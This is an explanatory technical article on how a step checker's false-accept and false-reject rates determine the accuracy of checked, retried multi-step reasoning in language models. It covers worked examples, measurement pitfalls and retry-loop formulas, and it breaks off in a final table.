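# How a step checker's error rates affect the accuracy of repeated-attempt reasoning

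## Checked reasoning and the two ways a checker errs

A multi-step reasoning process solves a problem through a chain of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Examples include long multiplication, mathematical proofs and the "chain of thought" that a large language model writes before its final answer. In checked reasoning, a step checker accepts or rejects each proposed step before the process builds on it, and after a rejection the process tries again. The checker, which most papers call a verifier, can be a model, a program or a person.

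Such systems are now used in research. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics in which a separate language model receives only one recorded step and the earlier steps it depends on. This model can re-derive quantities with its own tools, and it accepts or rejects the step, with a justification. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes Rethlas, which pairs a proof-writing model with a checking model. On one problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro working alone produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes.

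A checker can accept a wrong step or reject a correct one, and the two errors do different damage. The task is to use their rates to predict the end-to-end accuracy, which is the probability that the whole process ends in a correct answer.

### Why long chains fail without a check

The step accuracy, μ, is the chance that a proposed step is correct before any checking. If all n steps must be correct and each is independently correct with probability μ, the whole chain is correct with probability μⁿ. For ten steps at μ = 0.8, this is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

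Making each step more accurate only delays the decline in the chance of finishing without an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% accuracy per step, this chance drops below one half at 69 steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes just over a million moves with twenty disks. An unchecked process would need an error rate of roughly one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing it. Their system completed every move correctly. For each move, it drew several answers, discarded those whose form suggested a problem, and took a vote among the rest.

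Real chains depart from the baseline product μⁿ. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows without assuming independence that a chain is at most as accurate as its weakest step and at least as accurate as one minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities. For ten steps at 80% accuracy, those bounds allow anything from 0 to 80%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models do not maintain a constant step accuracy over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may come from harder tasks, since the failures were not randomly assigned.

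### One multiplication, step by step

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied checked reasoning on tasks small enough to follow by hand. In their multiplication task, each state is an expression of the form x × y + z. Each step removes a digit of x or y and adds its contribution to the running total z, so a correct step leaves the value of the expression unchanged.

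To compute 37 × 24, the process starts with 37 × 24 + 0. The first step should replace the 4 with 0 and add 37 × 4 = 148. Suppose it drops a carry and produces 37 × 20 + 128. The old expression equals 888 and the new one equals 868, so the checker rejects the step and the state stays at 37 × 24 + 0. A second attempt produces 37 × 20 + 148, which equals 888, so the checker accepts it. The next step replaces the 2 with 0 and adds 37 × 20 = 740, which leaves 37 × 0 + 888, so the answer is 888.

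A program that compares the two values would make no mistakes here. Yu and colleagues instead trained small neural networks to imitate such a program's verdicts, and these networks sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose the checker makes a false accept by passing the expression 37 × 20 + 128. The next step correctly computes 740 + 128 = 868. Because that step leaves the expression's value unchanged, even a perfect comparison of neighbouring states would not reveal an error. The single false accept has made the answer wrong, and only a recalculation from the start would expose the mistake.

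Errors also enter early and persist in longer tasks. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

Now suppose the checker rejects the correct proposal, 37 × 20 + 148. This is a false reject. The process returns to 37 × 24 + 0, having used one proposal and one check and discarded a correct step. The next proposal may be wrong, and the checker may accept it. A false reject can therefore reduce accuracy indirectly, as well as add time.

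### The basic quantities

After the false accept above, every later step was valid arithmetic, but none could lead to a correct answer, so it helps to classify states as well as steps. A process is on a right path if it can still reach a correct answer by going forward. Otherwise, it is on a wrong path. A step is correct if it keeps the process on a right path.

This is a stricter standard than local validity. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, describes a school problem in which a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. A language model began with 16 × 3 = 48. The equation is true, but the step is wrong because nothing in the problem calls for that product. The model reached $82 instead of $18 without writing a false equation. In Hegde's data from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and now old model, 67.1% of wrong solutions contained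 no false equations.

The step accuracy and the two error rates below all refer to steps proposed on the right path. Suppose a process with μ = 0.8 proposes 1,000 such steps, 800 correct and 200 wrong. A checker accepts 720 of the correct steps and rejects 80. It accepts 60 of the wrong steps and rejects 140.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy, μ | share of proposed steps that are correct, before checking | 800/1,000 = 80% |
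| False-accept rate, e₊ | share of wrong steps that the checker accepts | 60/200 = 30% |
| False-reject rate, e₋ | share of correct steps that the checker rejects | 80/800 = 10% |
| Precision | share of accepted steps that are correct | 720/780 = 92.3% |
| Likelihood ratio, Λ | (1 − e₋)/e₊ | 0.9/0.3 = 3 |
| Youden's index, J | 1 − e₋ − e₊ | 0.6 |
| Overall error rate | share of all verdicts that are wrong, μe₋ + (1 − μ)e₊ | 140/1,000 = 14% |

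The likelihood ratio Λ is how many times more likely a correct step is to pass than a wrong one. Aksu shows that acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by this ratio. In the example, the odds are 4 to 1 before the check and 12 to 1 after it. Youden's index J, a measure from the evaluation of medical tests, is zero for a checker that guesses. A checker that accepts 70% of all steps, whether or not they are correct, has e₊ = 70% and e₋ = 30%, so J = 0 and Λ = 1, and its verdicts carry no information.

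When rejected steps are retried, the accuracy of accepted steps, rather than proposed ones, compounds over a chain. If each accepted step has a 92.3% chance of being correct, a ten-step chain is correct about 45% of the time, compared with 11% without the checker.

e₊ is the share of wrong steps that the checker accepts, so the 60 false accepts give an e₊ of 30%, although they are only 6% of all steps and 7.7% of the accepted steps. The formal definitions in Yu and colleagues read as shares of all steps, but their derivations multiply e₋ by μ and e₊ by 1 − μ, which makes sense only if e₋ is a share of correct steps and e₊ a share of wrong steps. Both rates can also vary from task to task, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows in its analysis of checkers of whole answers.

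*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows both errors in a single model, Qwen3-8B. The model accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, where the correct result is x + 59. It also rejected a correct calculation of the area of a 4 by 5 yard rectangle, objecting to which side was which. A lenient checker tends to accept, and a strict one tends to reject. Among checkers of complete solutions, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

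### When "positive" means an error

Most papers call e₊ the "false positive rate" and e₋ the "false negative rate" because they count acceptance as the positive verdict. Others count a flagged error as the positive verdict, which swaps the two names. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) uses "false positive" for a spurious objection, such as a demand for unnecessary generality, and "false negative" for an error that the checker missed. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, likewise counts the rejection of a legitimate question as a false positive.

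The meaning of precision also depends on which event is counted, and the difference can be large. Hegde reports a detector with 87.6% precision, meaning that 87.6% of the solutions it flagged were wrong, but the counts in the same paper imply that only about 38% of the solutions it let through were right. Definitions can also change within a paper. In their discussion of reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues at one point reverse their own definitions, attaching e₊ to false negatives and e₋ to false positives. A reader who takes an error rate from the literature should check which event the author counted.

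### What happens after a rejection

Systems with the same checker can respond differently to its verdicts. A retry loop discards each rejected step and proposes another from the same point until the checker accepts one. The accepted step is then final, as in the multiplication example. Trace-back search is a retry loop that also undoes the previous step after a set number of rejections at one point. It can therefore recover from a false accept if the checker rejects enough of the steps that follow.

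In a rewriting loop, the process edits the rejected work instead of drawing afresh. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes one: a model receives a note on the first critical error in a solution and re-derives everything from that point on. Such a loop needs two further quantities, the chance that a rewrite repairs a wrong step and the chance that it ruins a correct one. In Dastidar's model the loop raises step accuracy only if

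(1 − μ) × (1 − e₊) × repair rate > μ × e₋ × damage rate.

If rewriting ruins one in five of the correct steps flagged by the checker in the table and repairs half of the flagged wrong steps, the gain is 7 percentage points and the loss is 1.6, so step accuracy rises from 80% to 85.4%. If it repairs only one in ten of the wrong steps, the gain falls to 1.4 points, which is less than the loss, and the loop lowers step accuracy. Hegde measured a repair rate of 12.3% and estimated that at that rate even a perfect detector, with the same number of retries, would add only about five points of accuracy. The repair and ruin rates don't apply to a simple retry loop, because each new proposal is correct with probability μ regardless of what happened to the last one.

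Real systems also cap the number of attempts, and they differ in what they do when they reach the cap. Yu and colleagues let the process continue without checks. Aksu's gate gives no answer. *Agent-Guided Process Verification* returns the latest corrected solution unchecked. Giving no answer counts as a failure in end-to-end accuracy, the share of all problems that end in a correct answer. Aksu separately tracks reliability, the share of given answers that are correct. A system can raise its reliability just by refusing hard problems.

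### What "more error-prone" can mean

With the step accuracy, number of steps, design and attempt cap held fixed, end-to-end accuracy is monotone in an error rate if it never rises when that rate rises. Whether it is monotone in the checker's errors depends on which of three different changes "more error-prone" describes.

One error rate may rise while the other stays the same. For example, the checker in the table, with e₋ = 10% and e₊ = 30%, might start rejecting 15% of correct steps while still accepting 30% of wrong ones.

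Both rates may rise together, say to 15% and 40%. The new checker is then worse on correct steps and worse on wrong ones.

A checker's total error, whether measured as the overall error rate or as the plain sum e₋ + e₊, can also rise while one of its components falls. At μ = 0.8, a strict checker with e₋ = 50% and e₊ = 5% gives far more wrong verdicts than a lenient one with e₋ = 5% and e₊ = 20%, but it accepts fewer wrong steps. The strict checker is therefore more error-prone in total, even though its e₊ is lower.

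Yu and colleagues prove that, in a retry loop with unlimited attempts and constant error rates, raising either of the checker's error rates alone lowers accuracy. Raising both also lowers it, because the two changes can be made one after the other. The proof does not cover a checker that makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, or a loop with limited attempts. A claim that a worse checker can or cannot give better answers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which error rate rose, how the other changed, and what loop the checker is used in.

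## Measuring the checker's error rates

Predicting accuracy from e₊ and e₋ requires estimating both rates from steps whose correctness is already known. This takes a rule for labelling steps as correct or wrong, a sample of steps from the generator (the model or person proposing them), and a count of the checker's verdicts under each label. A mistake in any of these can shift the predicted accuracy of a long chain by tens of percentage points.

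### Deciding what counts as wrong

As defined earlier, a step is correct if the process can still reach the right answer after it. Labels therefore have to record whether the right answer is still reachable, not only whether the step itself is valid.

In the multiplication task, the two tests agree while the solver is on the right path, because a step leaves the answer reachable exactly when it preserves the value of the expression. They disagree in Sudoku, the other task that Yu and colleagues studied, where each step fills in some blank cells of a 9 × 9 grid. Sometimes every blank cell has more than one possible digit, so the solver has to guess. Suppose both 4 and 7 fit in a cell and the solution has a 4 there. Writing 7 breaks no rule yet, but it makes the grid impossible to complete.

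In the theory of Yu and colleagues, that 7 is a wrong step, but the program that labelled their Sudoku training steps would pass it. The program checks only that a step leaves the existing digits unchanged and repeats no digit in a row, column or block. A checker that copied this program perfectly would accept every wrong guess of this kind, so its e₊ on them would be 100%.

Labels based on reachability take more work to produce. For Sudoku, a program can solve the puzzle and compare the current state with the solution. For a long calculation or a proof, one can run the generator from the current state many times and check whether any attempt ends correctly. This method produces errors in both directions, since the generator may miss an answer that is still reachable, or may reach the right answer through two errors that cancel.

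Many studies label whole answers instead of steps, by comparing each answer with a reference answer. Even these labels can be wrong, because the program comparing them may not recognise that two expressions are equal. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used other matching programs and two language models to recheck the mathematics answers that its main program had marked wrong.

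Labelling errors can bias e₊ upward. For example, the strict checker accepts 5% of wrong steps and half of correct ones. If it checks 800 correct and 200 wrong steps, and the labeller marks 2% of the correct steps as wrong regardless of the checker's verdict, the "wrong" group holds 216 steps. The checker accepts 10 of the truly wrong steps and 8 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured e₊ is 18/216, or 8.3%, instead of 5%. Labelling more steps by the same method would not remove this bias.

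The count also needs a rule for missing verdicts, since a language model can hit its length limit before giving one. Zhou and colleagues count a missing verdict as half an acceptance. Yu and colleagues' process accepts any step that the checker has not explicitly marked as wrong. The measurement should use the same rule that the deployed system will use.

### Counting verdicts within each label

Each error rate is a conditional probability, the share of steps with a given label that the checker gets wrong. But as noted earlier, the written definitions in Yu and colleagues read as joint probabilities, which are shares of all steps.

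Confusing conditional rates with joint probabilities can badly distort a prediction. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, the conditional rates were e₊ = 30% and e₋ = 10%, while the joint probabilities were 6% and 8%. Someone who put the joint figures into the accuracy calculation would predict that 98.4% of accepted steps are correct, when the true figure is 92.3%. Over ten steps, they would predict an 85% chance that every accepted step is correct, when the true chance is 45%.

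Readers can often tell which kind of rate a paper reports by comparing it with the share of steps that are wrong, which a joint false-accept probability cannot exceed. Yu and colleagues report that their largest multiplication model, with 16 million parameters, proposed a correct step 99.4% of the time on easy problems and had an e₊ of 11.3%. Only 0.6% of its steps were wrong, so the 11.3% must be a share of wrong steps.

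Measuring conditional rates does not require a sample with correct and wrong steps in their natural proportions, which is useful when wrong steps are rare. Zhou and colleagues selected eight answers per model and problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. Balancing the sample this way does not change e₊ or e₋, but the sample's precision and overall error rate do not apply to normal use.

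Steps have to be selected by their labels, not by the checker's verdicts. Labeling only the steps that the checker accepted is enough to calculate its precision but not its e₊, because the denominator of e₊ also includes the wrong steps that it rejected.

### Why first attempts are counted separately

A retry loop tries again only after a rejection, so it makes more proposals at some states than at others. Yu and colleagues count only the first proposal at each state because a model can propose the same error many times.

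Suppose the first proposal is wrong at each of ten states, and the checker accepts five of them. The first proposals alone give an estimate of 50% for e₊. At four of the five states where the checker rejected the first proposal, the second proposal is correct. At the fifth, the model repeats its error 45 more times and the checker rejects it every time. Counting all attempts gives five acceptances among 55 wrong proposals, or 9%, although the 45 extra rejections all concern a single error. Similarly, repeated rejections of one correct step would inflate the estimate of e₋. If every attempt were a fresh draw with the same rates at every state, counting all of them would not introduce this bias.

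First attempts may not represent later ones, however. In the multiplication tests, Yu and colleagues ran first attempts at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most likely output, and retries at temperature 1, where the output can vary. Step accuracy measured on first attempts therefore describes the model's most likely step, not the more random proposals that follow a rejection. Retries also occur more often at states where the generator or checker has difficulty. To predict how a retry loop will behave, one should also measure second and third attempts and report them separately.

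A checker's error rates also depend on the process that produces the steps. For the same 4-million-parameter multiplication model on the same class of hard problems, Yu and colleagues measured an e₊ of 2.4% in a retry loop and 26.0% in trace-back search. The two processes can visit different states, so the sampled steps should come from the process that the rates are meant to describe.

### The rates belong to a generator and a checker together

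The same checker can perform very differently when another generator writes the steps. Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models both as generators and as checkers of whole answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its e₊ was therefore 32% with the first generator and 83% with the second.

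Differences between the problems do not explain this rise, because Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and used one wrong answer per generator for each problem. They repeated the random selection eight times and averaged the results. The checkers' acceptance of correct answers changed much less, rising slightly as the generators became stronger.

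Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of errors the generators make. Weak generators more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or fail to give a final answer. Strong generators more often miss something early and then reason consistently from there, which makes the error harder to spot. This explanation is less certain than the measured rates, because another language model classified the errors.

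Fixed software tests show a similar pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compares the original tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with more thorough tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The paper also examines 19 reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a pass/fail verdict. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators. The pattern disappeared when the passing score was reset for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, an adjustment that pass/fail tests don't allow.

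An e₊ measured before a generator upgrade can make the upgrade look more useful than it is. Suppose the upgrade raises μ from 0.8 to 0.9 and e₋ stays at 5%, while e₊ rises from 32% to 83%, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B. The share of accepted steps that are correct falls slightly, from 92.2% to 91.2%. Someone still using the old e₊ would predict a rise to 96.4%.

Zhou and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect on fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before checking, and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

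### How to read a false-accept rate of 76–98%

Huang (2026), in *ReFlect*, reports some of the highest false-accept rates in this literature, between 76% and 98% for every combination of checking method and model. Huang tested nine methods, including asking the model to review its answer, running code, applying format rules and asking a different model. The tests used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 300 problems covering software repair, questions about scientific papers, logic, competition mathematics, household planning and financial tables.

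These figures are for final answers, not steps, and any answer scoring below 1.0 counts as wrong. On the questions about scientific papers, the score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in slightly different words can count as wrong, and accepting it counts as a false accept.

The denominator is also unclear. The abstract describes the figure as a share of wrong answers, which would make it e₊, but the appendix describes it as the share of all problems on which the checker accepted a wrong answer. The two definitions would often give similar numbers because the systems scored only about 17–22% on average. The 98% figure fits the appendix's definition only if nearly all of that system's score came from partial credit.

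A method that gave the checker access to the true answer still had a false-accept rate of 87%, which casts further doubt on the measure. Such a checker should accept few wrong answers, so the scoring rule or the way the system combined its checks may account for part of the band. Huang's results support a general warning about these methods for checking final answers, but they do not give a value of e₊ for a step checker.

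### How many wrong steps to label

Even with perfect labels, a small sample leaves e₊ uncertain. Suppose the strict checker accepts 5 of 100 wrong steps. The estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3% by the exact Clopper–Pearson method. With e₋ = 50% and μ = 0.8, the share of accepted steps that are correct could range from about 94.7% to 99.2%. The chance that ten accepted steps are all correct could then range from about 58% to 92%.

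| Wrong steps labelled | Accepted | 95% interval for e₊ | Accuracy per accepted step | Accuracy over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1–24.9% | 88.9–99.9% | 31–99% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6–11.3% | 94.7–99.2% | 58–92% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7–6.5% | 96.8–98.2% | 72–83% |

The lenient checker, with e₋ = 5% and e₊ = 20%, gives an accuracy of 95% per accepted step. This is within the range estimated for the strict checker from 100 wrong steps, so that sample is too small to show which checker is more accurate, even if the lenient checker's rates are known exactly.

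Uncertainty about e₋ matters less here. If the strict checker rejects 50 of 100 correct steps, the interval for e₋ is about 40% to 60%. With e₊ held at 5%, the accuracy per accepted step then lies between 97.0% and 98.0%. Accuracy depends on the ratio of 1 − e₋ to e₊, and the highest plausible value of 1 − e₋ is only about 1.5 times the lowest, compared with about seven times for e₊.

Labelling effort should therefore go mainly to wrong steps, which are often scarce. Finding 100 of them means labelling about 500 steps at μ = 0.8, and about 17,000 for the multiplication model that was correct 99.4% of the time. Even if the checker accepts none of the 100 wrong steps, e₊ may not be zero, because the upper end of the interval is still 3.6%.

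These intervals assume that the steps are independent. A hundred wrong steps from ten problems may contain only a few distinct errors, which makes the real uncertainty larger. A common remedy is to estimate the interval by resampling whole problems rather than single steps. Results can depend heavily on which problems are chosen. When *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* divided 140 programming problems into two random halves, the true success rates of the halves differed by up to 3–8 percentage points.

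### Pooled and per-problem rates

A rate pooled over many problems can mislead even when the sample is very large. Suppose half of a set of one-step problems are easy (μ = 0.9) and half are hard (μ = 0.1). The checker has e₋ = 0 and e₊ = 10% on both. The table shows the results of making one proposal for each of 1,000 problems, and of retrying each problem until the checker accepts a step.

| Problems | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected | Accuracy with unlimited retries |
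|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 450 | 5 | 45 | 98.9% |
| 500 hard | 50 | 45 | 405 | 52.6% |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 450 | 75.8% |

After one proposal per problem, the checker has accepted 550 steps, of which 500 are correct, so the pooled precision is 91%. With unlimited retries on every problem, only 76% of problems end with a correct step. The share is lower because the first acceptances come mostly from easy problems, while 405 of the 450 rejected proposals belong to hard ones. Retries continue until each hard problem has an accepted step, and nearly half of those steps are wrong.

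The pooled figure can also be too low. Suppose each problem takes ten steps, and every step has that problem's μ. Raising the pooled precision of 91% to the tenth power gives a predicted accuracy of 39%. The true accuracy is 45%, because the process solves about 90% of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones.

Predictions based on a generator's average success rate make the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Using each problem's own success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

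The example above kept the checker's error rates constant, but these also vary between problems. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers rejected more correct answers as problems became harder. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so a mistake in their solution could lead them to reject a correct one. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the largest multiplication model rejected 8.6% of correct steps on numbers of up to five digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in its training, it rejected 86.4%.

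Pooling can also exaggerate how well a checker separates right from wrong. If a checker gives high scores to every proposal on easy problems and low scores to every proposal on hard ones, its scores will track correctness across the whole set. This doesn't help a retry loop, which needs the checker to distinguish correct from wrong proposals for the same problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured this difference for a model that scored software repairs. The model scored a correct repair above a wrong one 79% of the time when the pair could come from any two problems, and 75% of the time when both repairs were for the same problem.

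The remedy is to estimate the rates for each problem, or for groups of similar problems, predict the accuracy on each, and then average the predictions. This requires several proposals per problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 32 answers per question to predict the benefit of making nine judge calls instead of one on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each call went to one of eight language models, chosen at random. With 64 candidate answers per question, the actual gain was 4.8 percentage points. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using judge rates pooled across questions and 4.6 points using each question's own rates.

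## Computing the accuracy of a retry loop

Once the step accuracy and the two error rates are known, the accuracy of a retry loop follows from a little algebra. Every attempt has one of three outcomes:

- the generator proposes a correct step and the checker accepts it, with probability a = μ(1 − e₋);
- the generator proposes a wrong step and the checker accepts it, with probability c = (1 − μ)e₊;
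- the checker rejects the step, with probability r = 1 − a − c, and the loop tries again from the same state.

In the earlier example, with μ = 0.8, e₋ = 10% and e₊ = 30%, these probabilities are 0.72, 0.06 and 0.22.

### Accuracy with unlimited attempts

Let q be the probability that the step the checker finally accepts is correct. The loop gets there if the first attempt is correct and accepted. It can also get there after a rejection, which leaves it exactly where it started, with the same chance q as before. Therefore

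q = a + r × q.

Since 1 − r = a + c, solving for q gives

q = a/(a + c) = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

In the example, q = 0.72/0.78 = 92.3%. This equals the precision calculated earlier for a single check, because every retry is an independent repeat of the first attempt. Retrying makes the checker more likely to eventually accept a step, but it doesn't change the proportion of accepted steps that are correct. Over n steps the accuracy is qⁿ, which gives the 45% found earlier for ten steps.

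Dividing q by 1 − q gives the odds form:

q/(1 − q) = a/c = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − e₋)/e₊ = μ/(1 − μ) × Λ.

This is the odds rule introduced earlier, which Aksu derives from Bayes' rule.

The odds form separates the generator's contribution from the checker's, which makes it easy to work backwards from a target accuracy. Suppose a ten-step chain should be correct 90% of the time. Each accepted step must then be correct with probability 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%, which is odds of about 94 to 1. At μ = 0.8 the generator's odds are 4 to 1, so the checker's Λ must be about 24. If e₋ is 10%, e₊ can be at most 3.8%. For a hundred steps, Λ must be about 237, and e₊ can be at most 0.38%.

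The permitted e₊ is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the chain. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), which derives the same formula for a loop that retries until acceptance, explains this with a bound. The chance that a chain fails is at most n(1 − q), so a chain with ten times as many steps needs about a tenth of the error per step.

### Why either error alone lowers accuracy

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for q by μ(1 − e₋) leaves the error rates in only one place:

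q = 1 / [1 + (1 − μ)/μ × e₊/(1 − e₋)].

If e₊ or e₋ rises while the other stays the same, the fraction e₊/(1 − e₋) grows, because a higher e₊ increases the numerator and a higher e₋ shrinks the denominator. As the fraction grows, q falls, and so does qⁿ. Yu and colleagues use this argument to prove the part of their Theorem 1 that concerns retry loops.

In the example, raising e₊ from 30% to 40% lowers ten-step accuracy from 45% to 35%, while raising e₋ from 10% to 20% lowers it only to 41%. The change in e₊ has a larger effect because it increases false accepts by a third, while the change in e₋ removes only a ninth of correct accepts. Making both changes lowers accuracy to 31%.

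At the extremes, one or both error rates can have no effect on accuracy. If e₊ = 0, every accepted step is correct, so q = 1 for any e₋ below 100%, and false rejects only make the loop slower. This is the case for a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof. The main theorem in Yu and colleagues excludes this case by requiring both error rates to lie strictly between 0 and 1. The version in their appendix drops that requirement, and its claim that accuracy always falls strictly as e₋ rises is false when e₊ = 0. It is also false when μ = 1, because there are no wrong steps to accept. If e₋ = 100%, the checker never accepts a correct step, so the loop either ends in an error or, when e₊ is also zero, never ends.

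### When checking beats not checking

Without a checker, each step is correct with probability μ. By the odds form, q exceeds μ exactly when Λ is greater than 1, which means 1 − e₋ > e₊, or

e₋ + e₊ < 1.

Equivalently, Youden's index J must be positive. The condition doesn't involve μ or n, so a checker that helps a weak generator on a short chain also helps a strong one on a long chain, if its error rates stay the same.

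A checker can improve accuracy even when most of its verdicts are wrong. With the same generator, a checker with e₋ = 60% and e₊ = 30% misjudges 54% of all steps, yet Λ is 4/3 and ten-step accuracy rises from 11% to 18%. By contrast, a checker with e₋ = 5% and e₊ = 96% misjudges only 23% of steps but slightly lowers accuracy, because it accepts wrong steps slightly more often than correct ones.

When the two error rates sum to 1, the checker takes time but leaves accuracy at μⁿ. When they sum to more than 1, Aksu notes that reversing the checker's verdicts makes it useful. The reversed rates are 1 − e₋ and 1 − e₊, which sum to less than 1.

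The condition e₋ + e₊ < 1 also appears when a fixed number of attempts has to be divided among many problems. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose giving each problem one attempt per round until the checker accepts an answer to it. They prove that, for a large pool of problems of varying difficulty, this yields more correct accepted answers per attempt than any other way of allocating independent attempts, provided the condition holds. Their argument relies on a rejection being evidence that the problem is hard. The chance of a rejection is 1 − e₊ − (1 − e₋ − e₊)μ, which is higher for harder problems only if e₋ + e₊ < 1.

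Meir and colleagues also simulated a noisy checker, with e₋ = 15% and e₊ = 8%, on 164 programming problems. With 164 attempts in all, their method solved 54.3% of the problems, compared with 24.9% for staying with each problem until the checker accepted an answer.

### What the formula assumes

The accuracy formula qⁿ and the proof above rest on these assumptions:

- Attempts at a step are independent, and μ, e₋ and e₊ stay the same however many rejections came before.
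- Every step in the chain has the same rates. If they differ, the accuracy is the product of the separate values of q, and raising any one error rate still lowers it.
- A wrong step is fatal once accepted. No later step repairs it, and two errors never cancel.
- A rejection is harmless. It returns the process to exactly the same state and costs nothing except time.
- All correct steps are equally good, so it makes no difference to the rest of the chain which of them the checker accepts.
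- The loop can make as many attempts as it needs.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves that the formula holds even when the checker is more likely to accept some candidates than others, as long as every attempt draws a new candidate. For example, if half the generator's errors are obvious and pass 10% of the time, and half are subtle and pass 50% of the time, the loop behaves as if e₊ were 30% for all of them.

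Most of the exceptions to the proof come from breaking the other assumptions. Yu and colleagues consider one such change, in which a rejection is a sign that the generator or checker is struggling, so later attempts are worse. They show that checking still helps if

e₋/[k(1 − μ)] + e₊ < 1.

Here e₋ and μ are the first-attempt values, e₊ is the highest false-accept rate on any attempt, and k is the smallest factor by which the chance of a correct acceptance changes from one attempt to the next. The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. If k = 1 and the rates are constant, later attempts are no worse than the first, so e₋ + e₊ < 1 is enough, but at μ = 0.8 the stated condition requires 5e₋ + e₊ < 1.

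### How many attempts the loop needs

Let T be the expected number of attempts at one step. The loop always makes one attempt, and with probability r it then has to start again, so T = 1 + rT. This gives T = 1/(a + c), and for n steps the expected total is

n / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

In the example, ten steps take 10/0.78 ≈ 12.8 attempts on average. If checking an attempt takes a quarter as much compute as proposing it, the whole loop uses as much compute as 16 proposals, compared with 10 for an unchecked chain.

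Yu and colleagues state this result for runs that end in a correct answer. It is exact for those runs because the number of attempts before an acceptance is independent of whether the accepted step is correct. Runs that go wrong may differ in length, since the checker may accept steps more or less often on a wrong path.

False rejects increase the expected number of attempts, while false accepts reduce it. In the example, raising e₋ from 10% to 50% increases the total from 12.8 to 21.7 attempts. With e₋ kept at 10%, raising e₊ from 30% to 60% reduces the total from 12.8 to 11.9 but also lowers accuracy from 45% to 21%.

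False accepts shorten successful runs on average by changing which runs succeed, not by producing a correct step sooner. A run that proposes a wrong step can still succeed if the checker rejects the step and the generator tries again, but the retry makes the run longer. With a higher e₊, the checker accepts the wrong step in more of these runs, and they fail. The generator was therefore right the first time in a larger share of the runs that still succeed.

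### Limiting the number of attempts

Real loops stop after some number of attempts, and their accuracy then depends on what happens at the cap. Let V_k be the probability that a step ends up correct when k attempts remain, and let V₀ be the probability that the fallback produces a correct step once none remain. If reaching the cap counts as failure, V₀ = 0. If the process takes one more proposal without checking it, V₀ = μ. Either way,

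V_k = a + (1 − a − c)V_{k−1}.

The solution is V_k = q + r^k(V₀ − q). It starts at the value of the fallback and moves towards q as the cap rises. With failure at the cap it becomes

V_k = (1 − r^k) × q,

which is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all, multiplied by the precision of what it accepts.

To see that each error rate alone still hurts, rewrite the recursion as

V_k = a(1 − V_{k−1}) + (1 − c)V_{k−1}.

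Raising e₋ lowers a and leaves c unchanged. Because V_{k−1} is a probability, 1 − V_{k−1} cannot be negative, so lowering a cannot raise V_k. Raising e₊ increases c and leaves a unchanged, which cannot raise V_k either. A higher V_{k−1} never lowers V_k, so the argument extends to any number of attempts. The only requirement is that the fallback does not improve when the checker gets worse.

The following figures are for the same example, in which unchecked accuracy is 80% for one step and 11% for ten.

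| Checked attempts per step | One step, failure at the cap | Ten steps, failure at the cap | One step, unchecked fallback | Ten steps, unchecked fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 4% | 89.6% | 33% |
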